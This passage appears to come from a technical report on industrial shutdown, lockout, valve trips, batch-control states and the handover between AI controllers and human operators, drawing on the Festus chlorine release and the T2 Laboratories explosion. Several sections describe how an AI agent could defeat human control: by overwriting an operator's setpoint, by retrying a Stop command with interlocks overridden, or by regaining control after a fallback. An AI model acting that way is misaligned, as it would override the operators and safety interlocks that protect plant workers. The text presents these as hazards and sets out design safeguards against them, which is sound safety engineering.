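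A push button only sends a signal, and another part has to act on it. For example, Schneider Electric warns that safe torque off no longer works if a damaged cable connects both of its inputs to an outside voltage. The button would still be pressed in, but the motor could produce torque. Once someone has opened and locked a disconnect switch, no signal can close it.

OSHA also counts a machine as energised if it contains stored energy, even after someone has disconnected it. The rule sets out six steps, which would look like this in the example cell:

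1. The technician identifies the energy sources: electricity, compressed air, springs, the raised arm and the pressurised solvent.
2. The technician shuts the cell down in an orderly way, so that the stop itself creates no new hazard. This could include parking the arm in its lowest position.
3. The technician opens the electrical disconnect and closes the air and solvent valves by hand.
4. The technician puts a personal lock on each of these devices.
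5. The technician vents the air, relieves the solvent pressure, props up the arm and waits for the capacitors to discharge.
6. The technician checks that the isolation has worked before starting the repair.

An AI agent could help with the second step by parking the arm and ending the run. It can't do the fourth, because only the authorised employees who carry out the work may apply the locks.

The fifth step can take time. If the 1,000-microfarad capacitor drains through a 50,000-ohm resistor, its voltage takes almost two minutes to fall from 565 to 60 volts. A heated block with a cooling time constant of 20 minutes needs about half an hour to cool from 150 to 50 °C in a room at 20 °C. If pressure or another stored energy could build up again, OSHA requires the technician to keep checking until the work is finished or the energy can no longer build up. EC&M's *Preventing OSHA Citations for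 Control of Hazardous Energy, Part 1* notes that locking a press's circuit breaker does not secure a raised ram.

The rule covers servicing and maintenance, while normal production generally falls under other rules. It does apply during production if a worker has to bypass a guard or put a hand into a danger zone, except for minor, routine tasks that have other effective protection. Unplugging a machine can be enough if electricity is the only hazard and the person doing the work keeps control of the plug. This would rarely be enough for the chromatograph, which may still contain solvent under pressure after it is unplugged.

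### A planned change to the US rule

OSHA has been considering since at least 2019 whether to accept some computer-based controls. Its request for information that year confirmed that control-circuit devices did not comply with the rule for servicing work, and asked about newer devices and robotics (OSHA, 2019). The federal agenda of 3 July 2026 schedules a proposed change for November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The agenda entry, reprinted in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classes the change as deregulatory and describes its costs, benefits and risks as still "under development". A proposal alone would not change anyone's duties, so push buttons remain excluded until a final rule changes that.

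Supporters argue that the existing rule can make work less safe. 3E's *LOTO 4.0* reports that Melissa Peters, a lawyer, told a congressional subcommittee that full lockout tempts workers to take shortcuts when they only need to clear a jam. She argued that modern sensors can often put a machine into a verified safe condition faster and more reliably than a person following a list of steps. The 2024 revision of a US industry standard, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, gave such methods equal status with lockout.

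Deaths and injuries after skipped lockouts, such as Regina Elsea's death in Alabama, give this argument some support. A safety function that acts whenever a gate opens doesn't depend on a hurried worker remembering a padlock. But this kind of function suits short interventions far better than electrical repairs, because safe torque off leaves the drive's terminals live.

Computer-based lockouts also fail in their own ways. Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has worked on hundreds of workplace deaths, told 3E about an electrician who nearly died after a contractor and a host company misunderstood each other about a shutdown. A crew powered down a computer system, and equipment the workers thought they had isolated came back on while the electrician was still working on it. Abrams supports updating the rule but is wary of relying too heavily on computers. At a site where an AI agent runs the equipment,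 someone might similarly shut down the agent's server, believing this makes the machines safe to repair.

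## Closing valves and shutting down a process

No single stop ends a chemical process. After a power cut stops every motor on a stirred reactor, the reaction continues, gas keeps forming, and feed may still flow in by gravity or from a pressurised tank.

The chemicals already in the vessel can release a lot of heat. Take a hypothetical 1,000-kilogram batch at 80 °C that still contains 60 kilograms of unreacted feed when the motors stop. Each kilogram of feed releases 2,000 kilojoules as it reacts, and it takes 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of the batch by one degree. Without cooling, the temperature rises by:

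Δ*T* = (60 × 2,000) / (1,000 × 2) = 60 °C

The batch could therefore reach 140 °C after the feed has stopped. A shut-off valve controls only flow, so heat and reaction each need their own means of control.

### From the signal to the closed valve

A common type of shut-off valve uses compressed air to stay open and a spring to close:

1. A button, a detector or a program switches off the current to a solenoid valve, a small electromagnetic valve on the air line.
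2. The solenoid valve shuts off the air supply and vents the air from the actuator.
3. As the pressure falls, the spring pushes back the actuator's piston.
4. The piston moves the valve's stem, which turns a ball or lowers a disc across the pipe.
5. The disc presses against its seat and the flow ends, unless dirt or damage leaves a gap.
6. A switch on the stem reports the position, if the valve has one.

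A control screen may show "closed" after the first step because some software displays the command rather than the result. Even the switch in the last step can't detect a leaking valve seat. An AI agent that needs to know whether flow has stopped should also check a flow or pressure reading.

The direction in which the spring pushes also determines whether the valve fails closed or open. Many motor-driven valves have no spring and stay where they are when the power fails. On the reactor, the feed valve and the steam valve should normally fail closed, while the cooling-water valve should fail open.

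A valve may respond differently to a loss of electricity than to a loss of air. Some solenoid valves latch, meaning they keep their last position without current. A shut-off valve with a latching solenoid can therefore stay open when the electricity fails but close when the air runs out. A "fail closed" entry on a data sheet is incomplete unless it specifies which loss closes the valve.

### Trips that need power and trips that don't

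A trip moves the process to a predefined shutdown condition when a measurement crosses a limit. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, current holds the shut-off valve open, and the trip cuts the current to close it. As with safe torque off, a broken wire has the same effect, so most faults in the circuit cause a shutdown.

The drawback is needless shutdowns. If a circuit has ten parts that each lose power once in 20 years, it will shut the process down without cause about once every two years. This is often acceptable, but a needless shutdown can itself be hazardous if it interrupts cooling or sends a surge through a pipe.

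An energise-to-trip circuit carries no current until it has to act. The same ten faults cause no needless shutdowns, but any of them can leave the trip unable to work, and nobody may notice until an emergency. Designers can reduce this risk by monitoring the wiring and adding a backup power supply. They may choose such a circuit for equipment that floods a room with fire-extinguishing gas, because an accidental discharge could kill the people inside.

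An AI agent can affect both kinds of trip by restarting a controller to clear a fault. If the controller's outputs lose power during the restart, the de-energise-to-trip valves close. Energise-to-trip functions that depend on the controller can't act until it is running again.

### How much gets past a closing valve

Suppose 5 kilograms of liquid per second flow through a valve that takes 10 seconds to close, and the flow falls steadily to zero. The average flow is half the initial flow, so the amount that passes is:

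*m* = ½ × 5 × 10 = 25 kilograms

Each second of delay before the valve moves lets another 5 kilograms through, so an AI agent's three-second delay would add 15 kilograms. Liquid already past the valve can also escape. If water flows at 2 metres per second, a pipe carrying 5 kilograms per second needs a bore of about 56 millimetres, and 20 metres of that pipe hold about 50 kilograms. Moving the valve closer to the tank may therefore reduce a leak more than closing it faster.

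Fast closure has its own danger. The moving liquid has momentum, and stopping it raises the pressure upstream of the valve, an effect known as water hammer. For a sudden closure, the rise is the density multiplied by the wave speed and the change in velocity. With water at 2 metres per second and a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second:

Δ*p* = 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2,400,000 pascals = 24 bar

This adds to the normal pressure. In the 56-millimetre pipe, the extra pressure pushes against the closed valve with about 5,900 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 kilograms.

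Whether a closure counts as sudden depends on the length of the pipe. The water next to the valve stops first, and the pressure wave travels back up the pipe to the tank, where it reflects and returns to the valve as a drop in pressure. If the valve finishes closing before the drop arrives, the pressure rises by the full 24 bar. For a pipe of length *L* and a wave speed *a*, the round trip takes 2*L*/*a*, which is 0.1 seconds for 60 metres and 1 second for 600 metres.

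When a valve closes more slowly and the flow falls steadily, the pressure rise is roughly 2*ρLv*/*t*, where *ρ* is the density, *L* the pipe length, *v* the initial velocity and *t* the closing time. The table applies this to the 60-metre pipe.

| Closing time | Liquid that passes | Pressure rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.25 kg | 24 bar |
| 1 s | 2.5 kg | 2.4 bar |
| 10 s | 25 kg | 0.24 bar |

Many valves don't reduce the flow steadily as they close. If the flow through a 10-second valve stays at 5 kilograms per second for seven seconds, then falls steadily to zero over the last three, 42.5 kilograms pass and the pressure rises by about 0.8 bar. Both figures are higher than the table suggests. An engineer has to choose a closing time long enough for the pipe to withstand the pressure rise and short enough to limit the leak, and an AI agent should not be able to change it.

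### The chlorine release at Festus

These calculations assume that the valve closes. At the DPC Enterprises plant near Festus, Missouri, four of five emergency valves did not close fully when a hose burst on 14 August 2002. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chlorine Release* (2003) describes how the plant transferred liquid chlorine from railway tank cars into smaller containers.

Chlorine detectors sounded an alarm at 5 parts per million. At 10 parts per million, the level that US authorities class as immediately dangerous to life or health, the system was supposed to close the emergency valves automatically. Staff could also close them by pressing one of several buttons. Air opened the valves and springs closed them, and the trip worked by cutting the current to their solenoids.

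The hose burst at about 9:20 am, while the staff were on their morning break. They had put the plant on standby. This closed the filling valves, but the tank car's valves and the emergency valves stayed open and the pipes stayed full of chlorine. The operations manager pressed the emergency button as he left the building.

The buttons and solenoids worked, but the five valves at the tank car ended up in these positions:

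- Valve 1, on the burst hose, was closed.
- Valve 2, on the line supplying air to push chlorine out of the tank car, was fully open.
- Valve 3, on a second chlorine hose that was still intact, was 60% open.
- Valves 4 and 5, on the plant's piping, were fully open.

The chlorine left the tank car through valve 3, flowed through the intact hose into the plant's piping, and came back out through the burst hose. Emergency responders reached the top of the tank car around noon and closed the manual valve that fed the burst hose. The leak continued until they also closed the manual valve that fed the intact hose.

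Corrosion had jammed the emergency valves. Moisture had entered the system and reacted with the chlorine and the steel pipes, and the corrosion products had built up around the valves' balls. Tests on two valves showed that closing them took more than 40 foot-pounds of torque (54 newton-metres), but the actuators could supply only 5 (7 newton-metres). "Fail closed" means only that the spring pushes the valve toward closed, and these springs were far too weak to overcome the corrosion.

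About 48,000 pounds of chlorine (22 tonnes) escaped over nearly three hours, an average of 2 kilograms per second. At that rate, valves closing steadily over 10 seconds would have limited the release to about 10 kilograms plus whatever remained in the hoses and pipes. Sixty-three people from the surrounding community sought medical evaluation, and the hospital kept three of them overnight. Three workers suffered minor skin exposure during the clean-up.

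The tank car also had excess-flow valves, which close automatically when the flow exceeds 15,000 pounds per hour, but they stayed open. The estimated flow was 16,000 pounds per hour, but the true flow would have been just below the limit if the tank car had held only 3,500 pounds less than the plant's records showed. These valves are meant to stop large releases during transport, so the plant could not rely on them during unloading.

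Staff had pressed the emergency button at the end of every working day. They did not check the position indicators on the valves, and the system sent no signal to confirm closure. An AI agent that monitored only the solenoids on the day of the release would have found them all switched off and could have reported a successful shutdown.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the hose burst because its braid was made of stainless steel, which corroded in chlorine service, instead of the corrosion-resistant alloy the plant had specified. It recommended that DPC verify hose materials, address corrosion from moisture, and adopt procedures to confirm that the emergency valves close. It also called for regular inspections by a manager, better emergency drills, and a faster way to warn neighbours. The Board recommended that the Chlorine Institute, an industry association, develop guidance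 on testing and maintaining emergency shutdown systems.

### Hold, stop and abort in batch control

The standby state at Festus was a pause, and a pause can leave hazardous material under pressure. Plants that make products in batches often describe such states in the terms of ISA-88, a family of batch-control standards from the International Society of Automation. The smallest step of a procedure is a phase, such as adding feed or heating the vessel. Rockwell Automation's *Phase commands* lists how a phase responds to three commands:

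- Hold takes the phase through "holding" to "held". A restart command can return it to "running".
- Stop takes it through "stopping" to "stopped".
- Abort takes it through "aborting" to "aborted".

E Tech Group's *Understanding S88 States* classifies "held" as a quiescent state and "stopped" and "aborted" as final states. A stop normally follows an orderly sequence, while an abort is quicker and not necessarily controlled.

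The plant's programmers, not these names, determine what a pump or valve does in each state. SIST's *Batch control* (2001), the Slovenian publication of the international standard IEC 61512-1, presents the states as examples and allows users to omit or add elements of its models. In *Basic difference between Abort & Stop Command*, a thread on a user forum of the automation company Emerson, a contributor notes that in some phases all three commands have the same effect on the equipment. The difference is that only a held phase can restart.

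Engineers also disagree about which command suits an emergency. Another thread, *When is it appropriate to abort a batch in the BOI?*, quotes help text from Emerson's DeltaV control system that calls an abort an emergency stop. One user objects that a physical emergency stop shouldn't necessarily abort the batch, and that plants more often use a hold because they can recover the batch afterward. A hold makes sense when the held condition is safe. At Festus, closing the emergency valves whenever the plant went on standby might have revealed the fault earlier, if someone had checked the valves' positions.

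In Rockwell Automation's software, Hold and Restart share one button on the operator's screen, and the state of the phase determines which command the button sends. If an AI agent has already put the phase on hold, an operator who clicks the button to hold it would restart it instead. Separate buttons would avoid this.

The command is also only a request. Sepasoft, which makes batch software, assigns commands to the batch engine and actual states to the programmable controller that runs the equipment. An agent that sends Hold therefore has to wait until the controller reports "held". In AVEVA's system, a critical alarm can also put a phase on hold without a command from the agent.

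### The same words in PackML

PackML (Packaging Machine Language) extends ISA-88's ideas to packaging and assembly machines. ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015) treats a machine as equivalent to an ISA-88 unit, such as a reactor. The same command names therefore apply to both, though a packaging machine and a reactor may need opposite treatment.

In PackML, a machine goes on hold for an internal reason, such as running low on material, according to OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*. OPC Foundation's *Held* (2020) explains that someone can clear a blockage or correct a fault while the machine is held. A machine can also suspend because of an external condition, such as a problem elsewhere on the production line. Reaching into a suspended machine is dangerous because, once that condition clears, it completes its preparations and returns to production automatically.

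OPC Foundation's *PackMLMachineStateMachineType* defines a stopped machine as one that is "powered and stationary" and can still communicate. A reset command returns it to its running states. But a stopped ISA-88 phase has ended for good, so an agent that learned what "stopped" means on one system could misjudge whether the other can resume.

An abort brings the machine to a rapid, safe stop. OPC Foundation's *PackMLBaseStateMachineType* distinguishes this software state from the emergency stop. In an emergency stop, the safety system trips the machine and also sends a signal that starts the abort. The machine can leave the aborted state only after someone has corrected and reset the fault and the controller has received a Clear command.

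The OPC Foundation's description follows the 2015 edition of PackML, but ISA now lists a 2022 edition. A site should check which edition its equipment uses before relying on these definitions.

### A reactor on hold

Operators usually want a packaging machine to stop moving, but it can be dangerous for a stirrer to stop. The table shows one reasonable design for the 1,000-kilogram reactor, assuming the reaction gives off heat and gas. The gas goes to a scrubber, which washes out harmful substances.

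| Function | Hold | Stop | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | The valve closes, and the controller records how much feed has gone in | The valve closes, and the remaining feed stays in its tank | The valve closes at once |
| Stirring | Continues | Continues until the feed has reacted and the batch is cool | Continues, on a backup supply if necessary |
| Heating and cooling | Heating stops; cooling keeps the batch at 80 °C | Heating stops; cooling keeps the batch at 80 °C until the feed has reacted, then brings it to 25 °C | Heating stops; cooling runs at full power |
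| Venting | Open to the scrubber | Open to the scrubber until gas stops forming | Open to the scrubber, with a separate relief line for higher pressures |
| Next step | The batch can resume | Staff rework or discard the batch | Staff find the fault, then rework or discard the batch |

During a hold, the 60 kilograms of unreacted feed still release 120,000 kilojoules. At 50 kilowatts, the cooling system needs 40 minutes to remove this heat. Losing the cooling water in that time could be disastrous, even though the screen may show "held" throughout.

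A programmer who took a hold to mean stopping every motor might stop the stirrer too. The feed could then form a separate layer and react slowly until someone restarted the stirrer and mixed it in. If all 60 kilograms reacted within five minutes, they would release heat at 400 kilowatts, eight times what the cooling system can remove.

Cooling too early during a stop creates a similar problem. A cold batch reacts slowly, so unreacted feed stays in the vessel and may react later, when the batch warms up. An abort cools the batch despite this risk because the temperature is the more urgent danger, and it may also require adding a chemical that stops the reaction.

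### When cooling fails

Many reactions roughly double in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature, but cooling increases much more slowly. If the cooling water is at 20 °C and the batch warms from 80 to 90 °C, the temperature difference grows from 60 to 70 °C, and the water removes only about 17% more heat. In a runaway reaction, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and each rise in temperature makes the gap larger.

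A runaway reaction destroyed the T2 Laboratories plant in Jacksonville, Florida, on 19 December 2007. The company was making a petrol additive in a process that released heat, and a water jacket cooled the reactor. In its 2009 report, the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the cooling had most likely failed. The plant had no backup, so a single fault, such as a water valve that failed closed, could have stopped the cooling. Staff reported a cooling problem about ten minutes before the reactor burst. The explosion killed four people and injured 32.

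Cutting power to this reactor would not have removed the hazard, because the chemicals in the vessel were producing the heat. The relief system could not handle the runaway reaction either. Such a process needs a second way to cool the batch or stop the reaction, ready before the batch begins.

### Shutting down in order

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the term "sequenced shutdown" for processes in which an abrupt halt could cause the release it was meant to prevent. A running plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and switching everything off removes those controls at once. Perez points out that under US workplace-safety law, a court that orders dangerous operations to stop can similarly allow them to be shut down in a safe and orderly way.

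In an ordered shutdown, each function keeps running until the process no longer needs it. For the example reactor, the order could be:

1. Close the feed valve and confirm that the flow has ended.
2. Turn off the heating and keep the cooling, stirrer and vent working.
3. Wait until the feed has reacted, which a sample or a heat balance can show.
4. Cool the batch to a temperature at which it is stable.
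5. Stop the stirrer and empty the vessel, if the material allows it.
6. Shut off the cooling and isolate the equipment.

The fourth step can take more than an hour. With cooling water at 15 °C and a cooling time constant of 40 minutes, the batch needs about 75 minutes to go from 80 to 25 °C. Any backup supply has to run the stirrer and the cooling for at least that long.

The Festus plant shut down in a set order at the end of the day. A worker closed the tank car's valves by hand, and the remaining chlorine went to the bleach process. The staff then put the pipes under vacuum and, finally, pressed the emergency button. Emptying the pipes first was sensible because liquid chlorine trapped between closed valves expands as it warms and can burst a pipe. But this order also hid the jammed valves, because no chlorine was flowing by the time the staff pressed the button.

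An AI agent shouldn't have to assemble such a sequence from individual valve and pump commands during an emergency, because it could choose the wrong order or lose its connection partway through. It is safer to store the sequence in the plant's controller and give the agent one command to start it. The controller can then finish the shutdown without the agent.

### When to stop only part of a process

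A partial stop is often better than a full one when a single action removes the cause of the problem and the remaining equipment keeps the process under control. If the reactor warms from 80 to 85 °C while feed is entering, closing the feed valve limits further heating while stirring and cooling continue. A full power cut would also stop the feed, but it would disable the stirring and cooling that keep the temperature down.

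The partial stop needs a limit beyond which a stronger response takes over. The designer might set the system to close the feed at 85 °C, then start full cooling and add a reaction-stopping chemical at 95 °C. The designer could let an AI agent close the feed earlier if it detected an unusual trend, but the trips at both limits should work without the agent.

A full shutdown is better when nobody knows where the material is coming from, when a fire threatens the equipment, or when the remaining controls are no longer reliable. At Festus, closing the valve on the burst hose was not enough to stop the leak because the chlorine had another route. Isolating one part of a plant requires tracing every pipe that can feed it, including pipes in which the flow could reverse.

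If a technician in the example cell sees solvent dripping, it is better to close the solvent valve, stop the chromatograph's pump and the arm, and keep the extraction fan running than to switch off the whole bench, provided that the fan is suitable for flammable vapour. If the fan is on the same circuit as the bench, switching off the bench will also stop the fan, and solvent vapour will build up around the leak.

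## Human override and the return to automatic operation

If a technician closes the solvent valve in the example cell by hand, the AI agent may still be sending commands to that valve. Whether it stays closed depends on the kind of override the technician has used. People use the word for at least five actions:

| Action | What the person changes | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one proposed action | One command does not go through | Propose another |
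| Replace a setpoint | The target value that a controller works towards | Write a new target, unless something blocks it |
| Take manual control | The person commands the valve or motor directly | Read data; in a sound design, its commands have no effect |
| Return control to a conventional controller | Fixed rules replace the AI's decisions | Read data until someone restores its authority |
| Bypass an interlock | A protection no longer blocks an action | Everything it could do before, without that protection |

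A person uses the first four to assert authority over the AI. A bypass removes a protection, which may also let the AI do what the protection prevented. Suppose an interlock keeps the solvent valve closed whenever the extraction fan is off. If a technician bypasses the interlock to test the valve and forgets to restore it, the AI can later open the valve with the fan off.

Beckhoff's *Override and Stop* uses "override" in an unrelated motion-control sense, to mean a change to an axis's target speed. The change takes effect only if no stop is active and the axis has not begun to brake.

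A veto also differs from an approval, because a system that allows a veto goes ahead if nobody is watching, while one that waits for approval does nothing. The permission switch in Toronto is broader than either, because it suspends the agent's permission to act until a researcher restores it.

### A Stop method that can override interlocks

OPC UA for MDIS, an interface between subsea oil and gas equipment and the control system above it, combines a stop and a bypass in one command. OPC Foundation's *6.11 MDISMotorObjectType* gives a motor three modes. The process sends the start and stop commands in Auto, an operator sends them in Manual, and nobody can start the motor in Off.

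The Stop method works only in Manual and returns an error in Auto and Off. To stop a motor that is in Auto, an operator has to switch it to Manual and then call Stop. Switching to Off may not stop a running motor, because the definition of Off rules out starting the motor but does not mention stopping it.

Stop has a single argument, OverrideInterlocks, which is true or false. An interlock can block a stop as well as a start, for example to keep a cooling pump running while the machine it cools is still hot. A command can override only the interlocks that the interface classes as "defeatable". If the pump's interlock is defeatable, a call with the argument set to false should leave the pump running, while a call with it set to true stops the pump even if the machine is still hot.

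An AI agent that receives an error might try again with the argument set to true. That would turn a stop request into a bypass, although retrying with a different value is reasonable for many software errors. The engineer who builds the agent's tool can fix the argument at false so that only a person can set it to true. The Stop method for robots doesn't raise this problem, since its only input is a stop mode, according to OPC Foundation's *7.12.2 Stop Method*.

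A bypass can also be hard to spot afterwards. In the valve sequence in OPC Foundation's *B.6.3 Valve command*, interlocks overridden by a command change to "not interlocked" in the list. A colleague or an agent who reads only this list can't tell whether the dangerous condition has ended or someone has overridden the protection. A separate record of each bypass, with a name and an expiry time, would show the difference.

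### Whose command takes effect

An operator's new setpoint may last only until the AI's next cycle. Suppose an AI system writes a setpoint every three minutes, most recently at 14:00, and an operator lowers it at 14:01. If the controller keeps whichever value arrived last, the AI replaces the operator's value at 14:03. The operator saw on the screen that the change was accepted and may have left by then.

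BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, avoids this with 16 priority levels, of which level 1 is the highest. According to the OPC Foundation's *3.2.1 Command Prioritization*, a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician may all try to control the same object, and the value with the highest priority takes effect.

Suppose an operator writes an air temperature at level 8, the level for manual operation, and an AI writes at level 16, the lowest:

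| Event | Level 8 (operator) | Level 16 (AI) | Value in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI writes a setpoint | Empty | 24 °C | 24 °C |
| The operator overrides it | 18 °C | 24 °C | 18 °C |
| The AI writes again | 18 °C | 26 °C | 18 °C |
| The operator releases the override | Empty | 26 °C | 26 °C |
| Someone clears the AI's value too | Empty | Empty | A preset default |

The operator's value stays in place through the AI's next cycle, but releasing it raises the setpoint by eight degrees at once. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that a client releases a level by writing an empty value to it, and that a command without a stated priority goes to level 16.

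This protection depends on how the installer set up the AI. If the AI also writes at level 8, its next command replaces the operator's. If it writes at level 5, which is for critical equipment, its commands outrank the operator's. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* lists level 8 as "operator override", but automatic life-safety commands at level 2 still take priority over it. Some points have no priority levels, so the newest command overwrites the previous one, according to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*.

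People also forget to release overrides. Schneider Electric's *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) covers programs that can't change a value because another process holds it at a higher priority. An AI that learns from its results could then wrongly conclude that its setpoint has no effect on the temperature, so it should read back the value in force as well as the one it sent.

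On other equipment, a switch sets where commands can come from. An ABB manual on ManualsLib describes a switch for electrical switchgear with three positions: remote, local and off. Its position signals to other functions who may operate the equipment. A technician who selects "local" would expect remote commands to have no effect, and this has to include commands from the AI.

The stop button beside a machine can also depend on such a switch. On an AUMA valve actuator, the local STOP button by default works only when the selector is set to local, according to ManualsLib's *Failure functions*. With this default, if an AI agent is closing the valve remotely, pressing the local STOP button has no effect. Another setting lets the button interrupt remote operation, but when the technician releases it, any command that is still present takes effect immediately.

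For work close to a moving robot, a person may hold an enabling switch, which usually has three positions. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze harder in fright. The switch allows motion but does not select which motion, so if the AI can still send commands, the person holding the switch is allowing the AI's next move as well as their own. The robot should therefore accept motion commands only from the handheld control.

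### Changing controllers without a jolt

A return to conventional control can disturb the process if the two controllers want different things at the moment of the switch. Suppose an AI has been setting the steam valve on the 1,000-kilogram reactor, and a conventional controller now takes over. It calculates the valve opening *u* from the temperature error *e*:

*u* = *K*<sub>p</sub>*e* + *I*

*I* is a stored term that accumulates, as in the holding arm's control loop. Say *K*<sub>p</sub> is 5% per degree, the batch is at 78 °C and the target is 80 °C. The AI has the valve 40% open, but the conventional controller still has an *I* of 60% from the last time it ran. If it took over now, its first output would be 5 × 2 + 60 = 70%, a sudden jump from 40%.

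For a smooth transfer, often called a bumpless transfer, the controller sets its stored term to match the valve's present position *u*₀:

*I* = *u*₀ − *K*<sub>p</sub>*e* = 40 − 10 = 30%

The first output is then 40%, and the controller adjusts the valve gradually from there. The controller also needs a sensible setpoint, so it may start from the AI's last one and move slowly to its own.

A smooth transfer is a poor choice when the AI has left the valve in a dangerous position. If the batch is at 90 °C with the steam valve 40% open, the same calculation gives an *I* of 90% and keeps the valve at 40%. If *I* then falls by 0.05% per second for each degree of error, the valve takes 80 seconds to close. It should close at once, so the designer needs a separate path that skips the smooth transfer in dangerous conditions.

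### When the link to the AI fails

When the AI stops sending commands, the equipment below it may keep the last value, time out and reset its outputs, fall back to another controller, or trip. Suppose the AI has opened the reactor's feed valve to 40% and the link then fails:

| Response | Effect on the feed |
|---|---|
| Keep the last value | Feed continues through the valve at 40% until something else closes it |
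| Reset the output | The valve loses its signal and moves to its fail position |
| Fall back | A conventional controller adjusts the valve towards its own target |
| Trip | The valve closes and the process moves to its shutdown condition |

Installers often use a setting to choose how a device responds when communication is lost. On a Festo unit that connects devices to a control network, a switch determines whether the output signals reset or stay as they were after a time-out, according to Festo's *1. Commissioning*. An ABB power supply unit for motor drives can ignore a communication break, issue a warning, or trip after a set delay, according to a manual on ManualsLib.

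Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure* describes a fallback for controllers that get their setpoint from a computer. If no new value arrives within a set time, the controller marks the old value as bad and "sheds" to another mode. According to a copy of the same manual on ManualsHive, another device supplies the setpoint in cascade mode. In automatic mode, the user supplies the setpoint and the controller keeps calculating its own output. In manual mode, the controller sends out whatever value a person has set, so the valve may stay where it is if nobody is there.

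Each of these choices comes with either "normal return" or "no return". With normal return, the controller's target mode still points to the computer, so the computer regains control when its data recovers. A computer that keeps crashing and restarting could therefore take control repeatedly. With no return, the target mode changes as well, and someone has to hand control back to the computer.

The length of the time-out also matters. If an AI sends a command every 180 seconds, a 60-second time-out would expire during every normal pause and trigger the fallback. A 400-second time-out tolerates one missed command, but at a feed rate of 0.1 kilograms per second, 40 kilograms could enter the reactor before the fallback begins. A separate signal every second, often called a heartbeat, allows a much shorter time-out. The heartbeat has to come from a program that checks whether the AI is still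 making decisions, because a communications program can keep sending one after the AI has frozen.

Some time-outs may also expire when nothing has failed. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on Emerson's user forum, a contributor describes a timer that expires if the setpoint is "not changed" in time. If this is literally true, an AI that correctly keeps the same setpoint could look like one that has failed.

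### Plants that keep a conventional controller in reserve

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that adjusted the cooling in Google's data centres every five minutes. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the on-site rules then took over smoothly. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, but gave no figures for how often operators took over or how well the transfers went.

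A more recent account from a data-centre operator, *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026), is less specific about human control. Benitez reports that Equinix passes its AI's temperature and humidity recommendations through a gateway, which automatically blocks any that would take a site outside safe limits. Benitez does not describe how a technician would override the AI, or which settings apply after the gateway rejects a recommendation.

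The point at which a fallback takes over also varies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in two commercial buildings where the AI handed cooling back to the existing control sequence when none of its available actions was safe. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a research factory in Darmstadt where an AI runs a heating network with two gas-fired heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The fallback there takes over only after a temperature has crossed a limit.

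The AI's commands overwrite those of a rule-based controller every 180 seconds. Simpler local controls continue to run the pumps and valves. In production mode, the rule-based controller takes over again if the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves the 45–85 °C range. The AI resumes automatically when the temperature returns to that range.

Returning control to the AI automatically is convenient for an experiment, and heating networks change slowly enough that a late intervention may do little harm. But if a bad decision by the AI caused the problem, the AI can make the same decision again as soon as the rules have corrected the problem and it regains control. Repeated switching could also wear out the heat and power units, which their manufacturer says should run for at least three hours at a time on average. The designer could require the temperature to return well inside the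 range before the AI regains control, and require a person's approval after the second fallback in a day.

The longest industrial record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. An AI developed with the automation company Yokogawa adjusts two valves on a distillation column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a 2026 presentation by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered those they accepted. The AI then controlled the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and it has been in routine use for more than four years.

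The AI works within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active. Operators can stop the AI and return to the plant's distributed control system. But that system never controlled these two valves well, so operators used to adjust them about every 15 minutes. If they stopped the AI, they would have to resume this work, with about 32 rounds of adjustments in an eight-hour shift. Staff who joined after 2022 may never have done this, so they need practice if the fallback is to remain usable.

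A run without takeovers is good evidence that the AI was stable, but it doesn't test how well a takeover works. Interviews with plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describe operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had a working control but were unsure of their authority to use it.

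### The time a person needs to take over

A person who takes over has to notice the problem, work out what the equipment is doing, choose a response and carry it out. Much of the experimental evidence on this comes from driving simulators, where drivers usually get their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds of a warning but need longer to steer steadily and take in the surrounding traffic. A quick first response therefore doesn't show that someone has understood the situation.

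These experiments don't provide a figure for a plant or a laboratory. A driver is already in the vehicle and can see the road, while a technician may be in another room and need to work out the state of a reactor from several screens. The process may also be in an unfamiliar condition. Gamble and Gao quote an operator who was amazed that the AI had learned to produce colder water than normal in winter. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept an AI that operates differently from the rules they know.

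The time available to intervene depends on the process. If the reactor warms by 2 °C per minute, it takes five minutes to go from an alarm at 85 °C to the limit at 95 °C. An operator who needs two minutes to reach the controls and two more to understand the problem has one minute left to act, and a phone call to ask for permission could use that up. Staff at T2 Laboratories had about ten minutes, but the Cruise car's pause was far too short for any takeover, so its designers had to build the right response into the car.

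Designers can shorten the second step by showing the AI's latest commands, the reason for the alarm and the time left before the next limit. If a person still can't respond in time, the automatic response has to be safe without them.

### Testing the graded sequence in ARC-2

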